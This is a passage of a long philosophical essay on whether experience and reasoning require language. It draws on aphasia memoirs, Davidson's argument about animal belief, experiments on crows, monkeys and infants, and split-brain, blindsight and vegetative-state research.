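A patient who finds a hidden rule and draws a diagram of it has information available for reasoning and action, which is good evidence of access consciousness. But these tests were not designed to find out what patients feel. Nautilus' *Language Is the Scaffold of the Mind* mentions the Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin, who went on writing music after a stroke left him severely aphasic. It is hard to imagine him judging a passage without some experience of how it sounded, but this is still an inference from what he did. People who kept or recovered enough language to describe their own case can tell us more about what they experienced.

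Jacques Lordat, a French professor of medicine, lost his language in 1825 and later regained it. He wrote that during the loss he could think about the Christian doxology, "Glory be to the Father", and grasp its meaning without recalling a single word of it. Armand Trousseau, a Paris physician, doubted that Lordat could judge his own mind reliably in that condition. That doubt is fair when applied to the doxology, which is made of words Lordat knew by heart, but it gives much less reason to doubt that he was awake and having experiences.

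While a brain tumour was taking away his language, the English art critic Tom Lubbock wrote that he had few words left but that his experience of the world was "essentially unchanged" (the phrase appears in Nautilus). He was writing at the time, so he did not have to rely on memory, but being able to write meant he still had some language.

The most useful case may be a monk whom André Roch Lecours and Yves Joanette called Brother John in *Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia* (1980). His epileptic seizures temporarily took away his language, sometimes for hours. He stayed conscious throughout and remembered the attacks afterwards. Lecours and Joanette also examined him during some of them, so they did not have to rely entirely on his memory.

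One attack began when he was on a train to a Swiss town he had never visited. He got off at the right stop with his luggage and looked for a hotel. He couldn't explain himself at the desk, so he used gestures and a medical card to show that he was ill. In the restaurant he couldn't read the menu, so he pointed to a line and got fish, which he disliked. He went to bed, woke with his language restored, and went to explain himself to the hotel staff.

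His story bears on each kind of consciousness. He had phenomenal experience, since he saw the station and tasted the fish. He had access to what he saw, because he used it to find his way around a strange town. He was monitoring his own condition, since he knew what was wrong with him and knew that the staff did not. He also seems to have kept a sense of himself as a person with a past and a future, since he looked for somewhere to sleep and remembered in the morning that he owed people an explanation. He later said that at the height of an attack he lost his inner speech too. But he may have kept fragments of language that neither he nor the doctors noticed, and he'd had many attacks in which to practise coping.

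Jill Bolte Taylor, an American neuroanatomist, had a haemorrhage in the left half of her brain in 1996, when she was 37. She described it about ten years later in *My Stroke of Insight*. The voice in her head fell silent, and she could no longer tell where her body ended and the room began. She lost her memories of her own life and with them much of her sense of being a particular person. But she remembered vivid sensations and a deep feeling of peace, and she did not report that experience stopped.

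The psychologist Alain Morin analysed her book in *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech* (2009). He believes that people normally become aware of themselves partly by talking to themselves about what they feel and do. He therefore connects the loss of Taylor's inner speech with the loss of her sense of individuality, her personal memories and emotions such as embarrassment. If he is right, inner speech contributes a good deal to reflective self-consciousness. He does not claim that inner speech produces experience, and Taylor's account is strong evidence against that idea.

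Even the link between inner speech and the sense of self is uncertain. A haemorrhage can damage many functions at once, and people don't usually need words to feel where their arm ends and the wall begins. If the bleeding disturbed Taylor's sense of her body directly, rather than through the loss of inner speech, it may have disturbed her memory directly too. Brother John also lost his inner speech, but he still knew who and where he was. So losing inner speech doesn't by itself cause the changes Taylor described, although it may have made hers worse.

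### What an adult's loss can't settle

These reports all come from people who had used language for decades, so they leave open whether anyone needs language to develop reasoning or experience. Brother John had learned through words what hotels and menus are, and Taylor could describe her body dissolving because she had always had the concept of a body. The Psychologist notes that Varley and colleagues' three patients were not brain-damaged from birth, so learning mathematics might still depend on language. Kean and colleagues also leave open whether children need language to learn to reason logically.

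The patients do show that an adult can reason without working grammar. S.A. might have learned to think in some new way during his decades without it, but G.S. had had only about two years, and the healthy people in the scanner had no reason to learn a new way. If Brother John was right that he tasted the fish, adults don't need language in order to feel things either.

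## Animals and infants

Crows, dogs and five-month-old babies have never learned a language, so if any of them has experiences, having experiences doesn't require learning a language. But some philosophers have argued that creatures without language can't even believe or want anything.

### Davidson's argument about belief

Davidson made the best-known argument of this kind in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). In the second essay, he retells a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

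Davidson asks what the dog believes. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, so does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? He also doubts that a dog could have any belief about a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He admits that people explain what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs, and often have no better explanation. But he points out that someone who didn't know how a heat-seeking missile worked might explain its movements in the same way, by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and would be wrong.

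Davidson didn't think these doubts proved that belief requires language. His main argument, as Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets it out, has three premises:

1. Hopes, fears, intentions and all other attitudes towards a proposition require a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature needs the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature needs language.

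If all three are true, a creature without language has no beliefs, hopes or intentions.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example about surprise. In it, he believes he has a coin in his pocket, then finds the pocket empty. If he is surprised, he both stops believing the coin is there and realises that his earlier belief was false, so he has a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks anyone with beliefs must be able to be surprised in this way.

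Davidson offers an analogy for the third premise. A man bolted to the ground could see which direction a tree was in, but he would have to look at it from a second place to work out how far away it was. Davidson thinks the idea of objective truth also requires two viewpoints on the same thing, one's own and another person's, with language to connect them. He admits he doesn't know how to prove this, but says he can't see how else anyone could get the idea.

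Ludwig replies that one person can supply both viewpoints. Someone thinks he sees a man on a hillside, walks closer and finds a small withered tree. If he has the concept of belief, he can apply it to his own mistake without anyone pointing the mistake out. The second viewpoint could also belong to an animal, such as Malcolm's dog. Davidson can't rule this out by assuming that animals without language have no thoughts, because that is his conclusion.

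*Davidson's Master Argument* challenges the premises by examining what "the concept of belief" means. If it means the understanding that children need to pass false-belief tests, then on the traditional evidence they acquire it at about four. But a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has beliefs, so the second premise, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, is false. Some researchers think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the third premise, that having the concept requires language, is false instead.

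Davidson probably meant something less demanding, understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. That would make surprise a good test, and babies seem to pass it. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched as she put one toy behind a screen and then another. They looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one toy than when it revealed two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes they don't expect.

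But a baby who looks longer may not be surprised in Davidson's sense. Her brain could register that a scene didn't match its prediction without her realising that she had been wrong. The experiments therefore count against Davidson's view without refuting it. Ludwig's objection is more damaging because it doesn't depend on how we interpret a baby's gaze.

Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't show that animals feel nothing. Davidson allows that a creature without beliefs could tell colours, tastes and sounds apart and learn new skills, but he doesn't say whether it would experience the colours and tastes. In a note, he says he sees no reason to treat creatures without thought or language less kindly than the rest of us, "quite the opposite". Roger Fellows, who defends Davidson's conclusion with a new argument in *Animal Belief* (2000), also holds that denying beliefs to animals has no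 moral implications.

### How higher-order theories can exclude animals

Davidson's argument does count against conscious experience in animals if we add Rosenthal's higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious only if the animal has a thought about it. A dog that couldn't think at all couldn't think that it was in pain, so its pain would never be conscious.

Carruthers, who ties experience to the faculty for thinking about minds, reached a similar result without relying on language. In 1989 he concluded that even dogs lack consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, he thought the argument was strong enough to oblige people to eradicate or ignore their sympathy for such animals. Searle thought that our ordinary judgements about dogs deserve more weight than such philosophical arguments. Human infants make Searle's position more attractive,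 because the same argument may imply that they lack consciousness too, and few people would accept a theory on which a crying baby feels nothing.

A supporter of higher-order theories can also keep the theory and reject the conclusion. Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, argues that some animals have conscious states and describes an experimental strategy for showing this, which he says fits his own theory. *A neuropsychological and evolutionary approach to animal consciousness and animal suffering* argues that suffering requires reflective consciousness, and for now expects it only in humans and apes. Apes have no public language, so even a theory that requires reflection need not require language.

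### Macphail's case

In *The Evolution of Consciousness*, Macphail reached the view that consciousness depends on language by elimination. According to Times Higher Education's *The pleasure principle and beyond* (1999), he distinguished feeling from self-consciousness and took pain and pleasure to be the most basic feelings. He objected to people's assumption that an injured animal is in pain because it behaves as they would, since an actor could behave in all the same ways and feel nothing.

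Macphail then asked what feeling is for. A reflex pulls a hand out of a fire faster than a decision can, so pain doesn't seem necessary for that. People with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can still guess what is there better than chance. Macphail found no obvious function for consciousness, and inferred that natural selection couldn't explain it. Since nobody could prove that any animal was conscious, he looked for the origin of consciousness in something that only humans have. He suggested that an innate competence for language lets infants form a concept of self, and speculated that nobody can have experiences without a self.

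An actor can show pain behaviour without being in pain, but such behaviour can still be evidence of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about access and experience, using fever and influenza as an analogy. People can have a fever without influenza, but a fever may still be evidence of influenza. A script and an audience explain why the actor behaves as if in pain, but we need another explanation for why a dog keeps its weight off a sore paw when nobody is watching.

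The argument about function is also weak. William James asked why burning hurts and breathing doesn't, if pain and pleasure have no effects. Pain and pleasure match an animal's needs remarkably well, and natural selection could have produced that match only if they affected what animals do. Even after a fast reflex, pain can still be useful, for example by keeping the animal off an injured leg while it heals. And if consciousness had no function, it might be a by-product of brains in general. The argument would then give no reason to link it to language unless we had already assumed that only humans are conscious. Macphail himself wrote early in the book that we shouldn't assume this just because only humans talk.

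Macphail's remaining step, from experience to a self, depends on what kind of self is needed for experience. An animal that can tell its own movements from changes in the world already has a simple kind. Telling the story of one's life is much more demanding and may well need language, but it's hard to see why feeling a toothache would. His theory is also about an innate capacity, not a language learned from others. Ildefonso presumably had that capacity all along, so the theory gives no reason to think he felt nothing before he learned to sign.

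### Two crows and a faint stimulus

If behaviour can be evidence of experience, researchers need to find behaviour that is hard to explain without it. Andreas Nieder and colleagues tried this with two carrion crows in 2020. On some trials they showed the crow a visual stimulus it could only just detect, and on others they showed it nothing. After a short delay, a coloured cue signalled how the crow should report whether it had seen anything. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) describes the experiment as a way of studying perception in animals that can't talk about it.

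During the delay, the crow didn't yet know which movement it would have to make, so the researchers could separate brain activity related to the stimulus from preparation for the response. Because the stimulus was faint, the crow sometimes reported it and sometimes missed it, even when the stimulus was identical.

Nieder and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a part of the bird's brain that resembles the prefrontal cortex in mammals. According to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, some neurons responded most strongly about 225 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and their activity reflected its intensity. Between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds, activity reflected whether the crow would report a stimulus. Some neurons showed this activity even when the crow reported a stimulus that had not appeared.

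Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, takes this to mean that brains very different from those of mammals can perform the computations needed for consciousness. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, gives the strongest alternative interpretation. The crow decided whether there had been a stimulus, and the neurons reflected that decision, but it might have decided without experiencing anything. Researchers have found similar activity in other species and described it only as the neural basis of a decision. Any animal that chooses from unclear evidence must have something in its brain that corresponds to its choice. The crows were also working for a reward. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* points out that a trained monkey answering "yes" or "no" is making an economic decision, whereas a person is reporting on their own awareness.

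The experiment is good evidence of access. The crow retained information about the stimulus for a while and could use it in whichever way the cue required, which a simple reflex wouldn't allow. Gutfreund objects that it makes no sense to speak of access *consciousness* unless experience accompanies it. He reports that Nieder and colleagues themselves say it's unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness.

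More recent work hasn't closed this gap. Maldarelli and Güntürkün's *Conscious birds* (2025) compares what is known about bird brains with three theories of consciousness. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to the collection containing their paper, reports that the evidence from birds so far fits all three theories and is less clear for self-awareness than for sensory consciousness. One of the theories distinguishes seeing a stimulus, which involves only sensory areas, from knowing about it well enough to report it, which also involves prefrontal areas. On that theory, the neurons Nieder studied probably have more to do with the crow's knowing about a stimulus than with its seeing it.

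### Monkeys that look the other way

Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) looked for something that people do only when aware of a stimulus. In the task, as Gutfreund describes it, a monkey earned a reward by looking at a circle that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before the circle appeared, a square was shown on the opposite side for either 17 or 400 milliseconds.

When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned that the circle would appear on the other side, and they looked there faster than when there was no square at all. When it lasted only 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People showed the same reversal, and they reported seeing the 400-millisecond squares but not the 17-millisecond ones.

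The brief square did harm, whereas we would expect a merely weaker version of the long one to help less. Gutfreund can explain this too. A flash attracts attention automatically, but an animal can learn to override that reflex only if the stimulus is conspicuous enough to enter working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. That might happen without the monkey being aware of anything.

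He also calls the argument circular, because it uses people's reports to interpret what monkeys do. That seems too strong. The researchers found that awareness and the reversal went together in people, and inferred that they probably go together in a closely related species. This inference by analogy could be wrong, but it doesn't assume its conclusion. It would be stronger if several different signs of awareness agreed.

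*A new no-report paradigm* adds another such sign. The researchers showed a face to one eye and an object to the other, which makes people see first one and then the other. Each picture contained a moving spot, and people's eyes followed the spot in whichever picture they were seeing. In six people who also reported what they saw by pressing buttons, eye movements identified the right picture 93% of the time on average. The researchers then used the method with two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw, so training to report can't explain the monkeys' behaviour. Some doubt remains, because their eyes might follow a spot they don't experience.

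### A late response in babies' brains

Sid Kouider and colleagues (2013) couldn't train babies to report what they saw, so they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 80 infants aged five, 12 and 15 months. The babies saw faces for different lengths of time, with other images just before and after to make the faces harder to see. In adults, a late brain response to such pictures increases sharply at about the point where people start to report seeing them, rather than growing steadily as the pictures become easier to see.

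The infants had a late response with a similar pattern. In the older babies, it began about 750 milliseconds after the face appeared. In the five-month-olds, it was weaker and began after about 900 milliseconds, compared with about 300 in adults. Kouider and colleagues concluded that the mechanisms of conscious perception are already present in infancy but are much slower than in adults.

The main doubt is whether the late response is part of seeing a face or of what the brain does afterwards. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* (2015) reports a late wave that peaked at around 1,000 milliseconds in a similar experiment, and notes that other researchers have linked it to recognition memory. Adult studies strengthen the doubt. In *Later Positivity Reflects Post-perceptual Processes*, Ye and Lyu (2019) asked people to report a stimulus either immediately or after a delay.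 The delay changed the late response but not an earlier one that was also associated with awareness. *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* (2026) also questions whether a late wave is the mark of conscious perception in adults, and finds differences in earlier activity towards the back of the brain.

If these studies are right, Kouider's result is weaker evidence that babies are conscious, but not evidence that they aren't. The late wave may be a consequence of experience, like the activity of the memory neurons that Aru and colleagues discuss. In that case a five-month-old might see the face well before 900 milliseconds, and the slow part would be remembering it.

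### What wordless creatures may be unable to work out

Even if babies have experiences, language may give them abilities they would otherwise lack, and logic is a good candidate. If a sticker is in cup A or cup B, and it isn't in A, it must be in B. Philosophers call this inference a *disjunctive syllogism*. Many animals will go to B after seeing that A is empty, but they might simply avoid empty cups and try whatever is left.

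Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) used four cups to tell these possibilities apart. They hid one sticker in one of two cups on the left and another in one of two cups on the right, then showed the child that one of the left-hand cups was empty. The other left-hand cup must contain a sticker, while each cup on the right has only an even chance of containing one. A child who avoids the empty cup and picks at random from the other three will choose the certain one a third of the time. Children aged three and over tended to choose it, but those aged two and a half didn't.

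Other researchers disagree about whether infants and animals can make this inference. One group reported signs of it in infants aged 12 and 19 months, and another concluded that monkeys can make it. In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Carey (2023) cites both studies but finds no good evidence that any creature without language makes this inference. She thinks that animals and young infants probably don't make logical inferences at all.

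Even if Carey is right, language may not be what makes the difference. Two-and-a-half-year-olds already talk, so they may need particular words, such as "or" and "not", or just a better memory for cups. S.A. and G.S. could still find hidden rules after losing most of their language, so people would need language at most to acquire this kind of reasoning.

### The New York Declaration and its critics

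In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It states that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of such experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It also states that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect these animals.

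The declaration records its signatories' opinion of the evidence and adds no new evidence. Gutfreund rejects even the claim about mammals and birds. He thinks science can study an animal's behaviour and brain but can never establish whether it feels anything, and that people credit animals with feelings because the animals resemble them. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls verbal report the gold standard for assessing consciousness and warns against relying on "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". He also argues that much of what looks like fear, in people as well as in rats, comes from a defensive circuit separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience.

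Neither criticism implies that language produces consciousness. If speech is the best evidence of experience, we will know less about creatures that can't speak, just as we know less about the dreams of people who forget them. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* takes a middle position on the evidence from vision, memory and other abilities. These studies give some indication of which animals might be conscious, but none of them proves that animals are.

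### Can a defender of the language thesis dismiss all of this?

Someone who believes that experience requires language can say that the crow made its decision, the monkey used its working memory and the baby stored a face, all unconsciously. They can say something similar about any other nonverbal sign of consciousness. The experiments then can't refute the theory, but they can't support it either. Even if the crows had failed, that wouldn't have been evidence for the theory, because it is compatible with either result.

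The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this strategy assumes consciousness explains nothing except what people say. A sceptic needs that assumption to rule out all nonverbal evidence, because any behaviour that consciousness helps to explain can be evidence of it. But a person who sees a square on the left and looks to the right seems to be acting on what she saw, whether or not anyone asks her about it.

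The reply is only a stipulation unless its defenders can show that unconscious processing is enough. They could look for people who sincerely deny seeing a cue yet learn to look away from it, or who can apply a new rule to a faint stimulus several seconds after failing to notice it. Gutfreund cites research on working memory without consciousness, which is the right kind of evidence. But the people in Ben-Haim's experiment looked the right way in advance only when they reported seeing the cue.

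The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes looking for a group of abilities that are stronger when people perceive a stimulus consciously than when they perceive it unconsciously. He expects the list to change as researchers learn more. Defenders of the language thesis could also predict that some of these abilities will never appear in animals, and will appear in deaf adults only once they have learned a first language. If they were right, the thesis would have real evidence behind it.

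A test of whether consciousness depends on language would need an ability that ordinary speakers show or lose depending on whether they are aware of the stimulus, while their command of language stays the same. Deduction would be unsuitable because it might need words for reasons unrelated to experience. The reversal that the monkeys showed without language meets the condition.

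## Split brains, blindsight and unresponsive patients: when speech is the evidence for awareness

Researchers usually find out whether people were aware of something by asking them. In the late nineteenth century, the physiologist David Ferrier warned that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches its foot might be only a reflex, whereas humans can say what they feel. In *A little history goes a long way*, LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) trace much of today's research on consciousness to studies of patients who responded correctly to things they denied seeing.

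Asking people what they experience is sensible, but researchers go wrong when they treat the lack of an answer as a lack of experience. Suppose a clinic counts patients as aware of a photograph only if they can say what is in it. A woman with global aphasia smiles at a photograph of her daughter but can't say anything about it, so the clinic records her as unaware. Everyone it records as aware will have language, so it could report a perfect correlation between language and awareness whatever its patients experienced.

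A patient who says "I didn't see anything" has given at least some evidence about her experience, but the woman with aphasia has said nothing about hers either way.

### The operation and the standard test

Epileptic seizures can spread from one half of the brain to the other through the *corpus callosum*, the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting them. When drugs don't control the seizures, surgeons sometimes cut this bundle. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers with different views of what the operation does to consciousness, reports that patients generally behave normally around other people and feel unchanged.

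The effects become obvious when researchers send information to one hemisphere at a time:

1. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen.
2. A researcher flashes a picture to the left of the dot for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for the patient to look straight at it. Only the right hemisphere receives the picture.
3. The researcher asks what the patient saw. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people, and the patient says "nothing".
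4. The researcher asks the patient to pick out a matching object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. The patient chooses correctly.

A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and couldn't explain why he had drawn it.

If people are conscious only of what they can talk about, Joe was not conscious of the word. But his spoken answer came from his left hemisphere, which hadn't received the word. If the right hemisphere has experiences of its own, the left hemisphere can't report them.

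### A boy who spelled out his answers

In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) found a way to question the right hemisphere of a boy they call P.S. His right hemisphere couldn't speak, but it could spell with Scrabble letters and understood far more language than that of any other split-brain patient they knew of. The examiner asked a question aloud with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?", and flashed "are you" in his left visual field. P.S. couldn't say what the missing words were, so his left hemisphere didn't know the question. He spelled his name, "Paul", mostly with his left hand.

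In the same way, his right hemisphere named his girlfriend, described his mood as "good" and knew that the next day was Sunday. When asked what job he would choose, it spelled "automobile race", while his left hemisphere said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. Both hemispheres also rated words from good to bad, and in the first session the right was consistently more negative. About a month later, when P.S. rated how much he liked various people and things, the hemispheres agreed on 12 of 16 words. He was calm that day, but had been hard to manage on the day of the first session.

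LeDoux and colleagues concluded that the right hemisphere had a sense of self, feelings and plans of its own. They also suggested that a rich language may be necessary for some of the richer aspects of mental life, because all other split-brain patients had much less language in the right hemisphere and showed no comparable evidence of consciousness there.

But a right hemisphere could pass this test only if it could read the question and spell the answer. LeDoux and colleagues acknowledged that the link with language might be spurious, and their method would have produced that link even if every patient's right hemisphere was conscious. The case of P.S. shows that a hemisphere can communicate a good deal without being able to speak. But because his right hemisphere had language, the case can't show what a hemisphere experiences when it lacks language.

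Michael Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (*Scientific American*, 1998) describes J.W., a split-brain patient who began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation. It seems more likely that the hemisphere learned to talk about things it could already see than that it became conscious after 13 unconscious years, as using speech as the test of consciousness would imply.

### The interpreter

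Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's foot on the right and a snowstorm on the left, then had him choose a card with each hand. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, so each card matched the picture seen by the hemisphere controlling that hand. When they asked him about the shovel, the answer had to come from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he began, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

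Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations the *interpreter*, and places it in the left hemisphere. He thinks it looks for reasons even where there are none. In one experiment, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order. Most people look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient, like a rat, always chooses the top, which is right 80% of the time.

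Gazzaniga concludes that both hemispheres can be called conscious but that the left's consciousness "far surpasses" the right's. The experiments support this if he means reflective self-consciousness, since explaining one's own choices is a large part of that. But they don't show that the patient's right hemisphere saw the snowstorm any less vividly. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* also describes the interpreter as depending on the ability to draw inferences, not only on language.

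The answer about the chicken shed also shows that a sincere and fluent report can be wrong. But that report was wrong about the reason for a choice, and people are presumably more reliable when they report whether they saw a chicken's foot.

### One mind or two?

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard account in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. Neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both could indicate where something had appeared, and usually what it was, anywhere in view. They did about equally well whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. The type of response made little difference even when the patients were very confident, and the researchers took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation divides perception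 but leaves one conscious person.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that a patient who says he saw "nothing" may have seen that something was there but couldn't identify it or find its name.

Other researchers think the hemispheres are two separate agents that send each other signals. For example, the left hemisphere might learn where the right one saw a light from a slight movement of the eyes or face. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, reply that patients have little reason to develop such signals, because moving their eyes normally shows both hemispheres the whole scene. They also think the signals could carry too little information to explain the results.

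Their own new experiment raises a doubt about using confidence as a measure of awareness. A patient called DDC judged whether two shapes were the same. With one shape on each side of the dot, he did no better than chance but was highly confident on 52% of trials. With both shapes on the same side, he did better than chance but was highly confident on only 21%. He may well have seen all the shapes consciously, but his confidence did not show whether his brain had brought the two together, which matters for deciding whether he had one mind or two.

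Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three more patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and found the classic split in all of them. A fourth, who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed no split. The results for one of the first three, a woman called TJ, are particularly relevant to language.

| What TJ had to do | Correct |
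|---|---|
| Show where someone had touched her fingers, using the thumb of the same hand | 26 of 26 |
| Show the matching place on the other hand | 4 of 30 |
| Make a gesture on spoken command with her right hand | 3 of 3 |
| Make a gesture on spoken command with her left hand | 4 of 12 |
| Copy a gesture with her left hand | 9 of 9 |
| Copy a pattern in coloured blocks with her left hand | 5 of 6 |
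| Copy a pattern in coloured blocks with her right hand | 0 of 2 |

When the researchers put an object in TJ's left hand, she said she felt nothing. She could easily locate touches on that hand if she answered with the same hand. Her right hemisphere seems to understand little speech, since her left hand could copy gestures that it couldn't make on command. But that hemisphere was better than the left at the block task. When her right hand failed at the task, TJ said something must be wrong with her eyesight, which sounds like an explanation produced by the interpreter. Some of these results come from very few trials, because the researchers stopped when she became frustrated.

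The disagreement continues in the abstracts of a March 2026 Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Edward de Haan argues for a single agent. Michael Miller, who worked with Bekir, reports that some of the new patients showed no sign of unified control on a version of Pinto's task. Koch argues for two minds, as his preferred theory of consciousness predicts.

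If Koch is right, TJ's right hemisphere may have its own experiences despite having very little language. If de Haan is right, TJ may have felt the object but been unable to say so. On either view, there would have been an experience even though she said she felt nothing. But her right hemisphere might also have located the touches without any experience, in which case her statement was true.

### Does the hemisphere without language work less consciously?

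In *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (2021), the neurologist Guido Gainotti proposes that language has made the left hemisphere more conscious and deliberate, while the right works more automatically.

Gainotti sets out the evidence in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2023). After damage to the right hemisphere, many people ignore things on their left, a condition called *neglect*. In one study, patients searching for all the lines on a page missed fewer on the left if they erased each line they found than if they crossed it out. The crossed-out lines on the right had kept attracting their attention, so these patients had apparently lost an automatic way of directing attention to the left. In another study, researchers hid emotional faces from awareness by showing a second image straight afterwards. The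 hidden faces still produced a response in the right amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, but not in the left one. He also finds that patients are more often unaware of their neglect than of paralysis on their left side.

These findings suggest that the right hemisphere does a lot of automatic work. They don't show that it experiences less, because a hemisphere could direct attention automatically and still support vivid experience of whatever it attends to. Most patients who are unaware of their neglect still have the left hemisphere's language and can talk about their illness, so language evidently isn't enough to make them aware of the neglect.

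Researchers usually test for unawareness of paralysis by asking patients about their disabilities, but many people with damage to the left hemisphere have aphasia and can't answer. In 2009 Gianna Cocchini and colleagues used a test that relied on pictures and much less on speech. They found that this unawareness was more common after left-hemisphere damage than earlier studies had suggested.

Gainotti's claim is in any case about degree. He cites Searle, who didn't think that language produces consciousness.

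### Blindsight

Blindsight, which Macphail used in his argument about animals, can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, where most information from the eyes first reaches the cortex. Weiskrantz reports in *Blindsight revisited* that some patients can tell which way a line is tilted or a spot is moving in a part of their view where they don't acknowledge seeing anything. Some can distinguish wavelengths of light there without experiencing colour.

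In 1974 Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., a man whose surgeon had removed part of the visual cortex in his right hemisphere. D.B. said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O. He was astonished to learn how well he had done.

In *Thought without Language: Thought without Awareness?* (1997), Weiskrantz asks what might be possible without a natural language, setting aside the language of thought. He quotes two examples of wordless thought from the philosopher Bede Rundle. Someone can think how a room would look with the furniture rearranged. Someone who trips on the stairs may say he thought there was one stair fewer, though he wasn't attending to the stairs. The first thought is presumably conscious and the second isn't, so the lack of words doesn't show whether the thinker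 is aware of the thought.

Blindsight is still the best case for linking awareness with report. Judged by his correct answers, D.B. could see. Only his comments revealed that something was missing. Someone who doubts that animals or people with severe aphasia are conscious can say that they are like D.B. but can't tell us so. TJ's left hand would be another example.

D.B. had lost part of his visual cortex but none of his language. He would have described an X if it had appeared on his right. His report is good evidence that he lacked the experience, but lack of language can't be the reason.

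The comment doesn't have to be in words, either. Weiskrantz and colleagues gave another patient, G.Y., one pair of keys to report which way a spot had moved and a second pair to report whether he had been aware of anything. He often got the direction right even when he pressed the key for "unaware". He had to understand verbal instructions, so this shows only that the answer needn't be verbal.

Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig went further in 1995 by testing monkeys that had lost the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could touch the place where a light had appeared in the affected half of their view. But when they were given a panel to press if there had been no light, they pressed it after lights in that half. Even without language, they apparently distinguished seeing from something like D.B.'s guessing. Like the crows, though, the monkeys were working for a reward, so their choices may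 not have been reports of their experience.

Some philosophers doubt that blindsight is unconscious. Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have very faint or strange conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. If he is right, people can explicitly deny an experience they are having, which weakens the main case for trusting reports over behaviour.

These people also behave differently from one another. D.B. needed encouragement to guess about things on his blind side, whereas Brother John, the monk whose seizures took away his language, pointed to a line on a menu because he wanted dinner. When someone without language uses what they see for their own purposes, their sight is harder to dismiss as blindsight.

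### Patients who follow commands only in their brains

Some people with severe brain injuries are awake but show no sign of awareness, a condition doctors call a vegetative state. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006) asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her house. As Block recounts in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, the first request activated an area involved in movement and the second an area involved in recognising places. Her scans looked just like those of healthy people.

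The neurologist Paul Matthews objected that the word "tennis" might have triggered the brain activity automatically. Owen replied that the activity lasted 30 seconds, until he asked the patient to stop. Another neurologist, Lionel Naccache, objected that researchers establish consciousness from people's reports of their own mental states, and that she had given none. Block thinks that deliberately imagining something is as good a sign of consciousness as moving a hand, though neither is infallible.

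In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues used the method to ask questions. One patient imagined playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, including one about his father's name.

Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested many more people in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Of 353 patients with brain injuries, 241 did not visibly respond to commands. The researchers asked them to imagine activities such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, electrodes on the scalp, or both. In 60 of the 241 (25%), the recordings repeatedly showed that they were following the instructions. Someone judging these patients only by what they could say or do would have missed their ability to follow instructions, which requires attention, memory and understanding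 of speech.

The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands, but only 43 of them (38%) passed the same test. Since most patients known to understand commands failed it, failing is poor evidence that a patient is unconscious.

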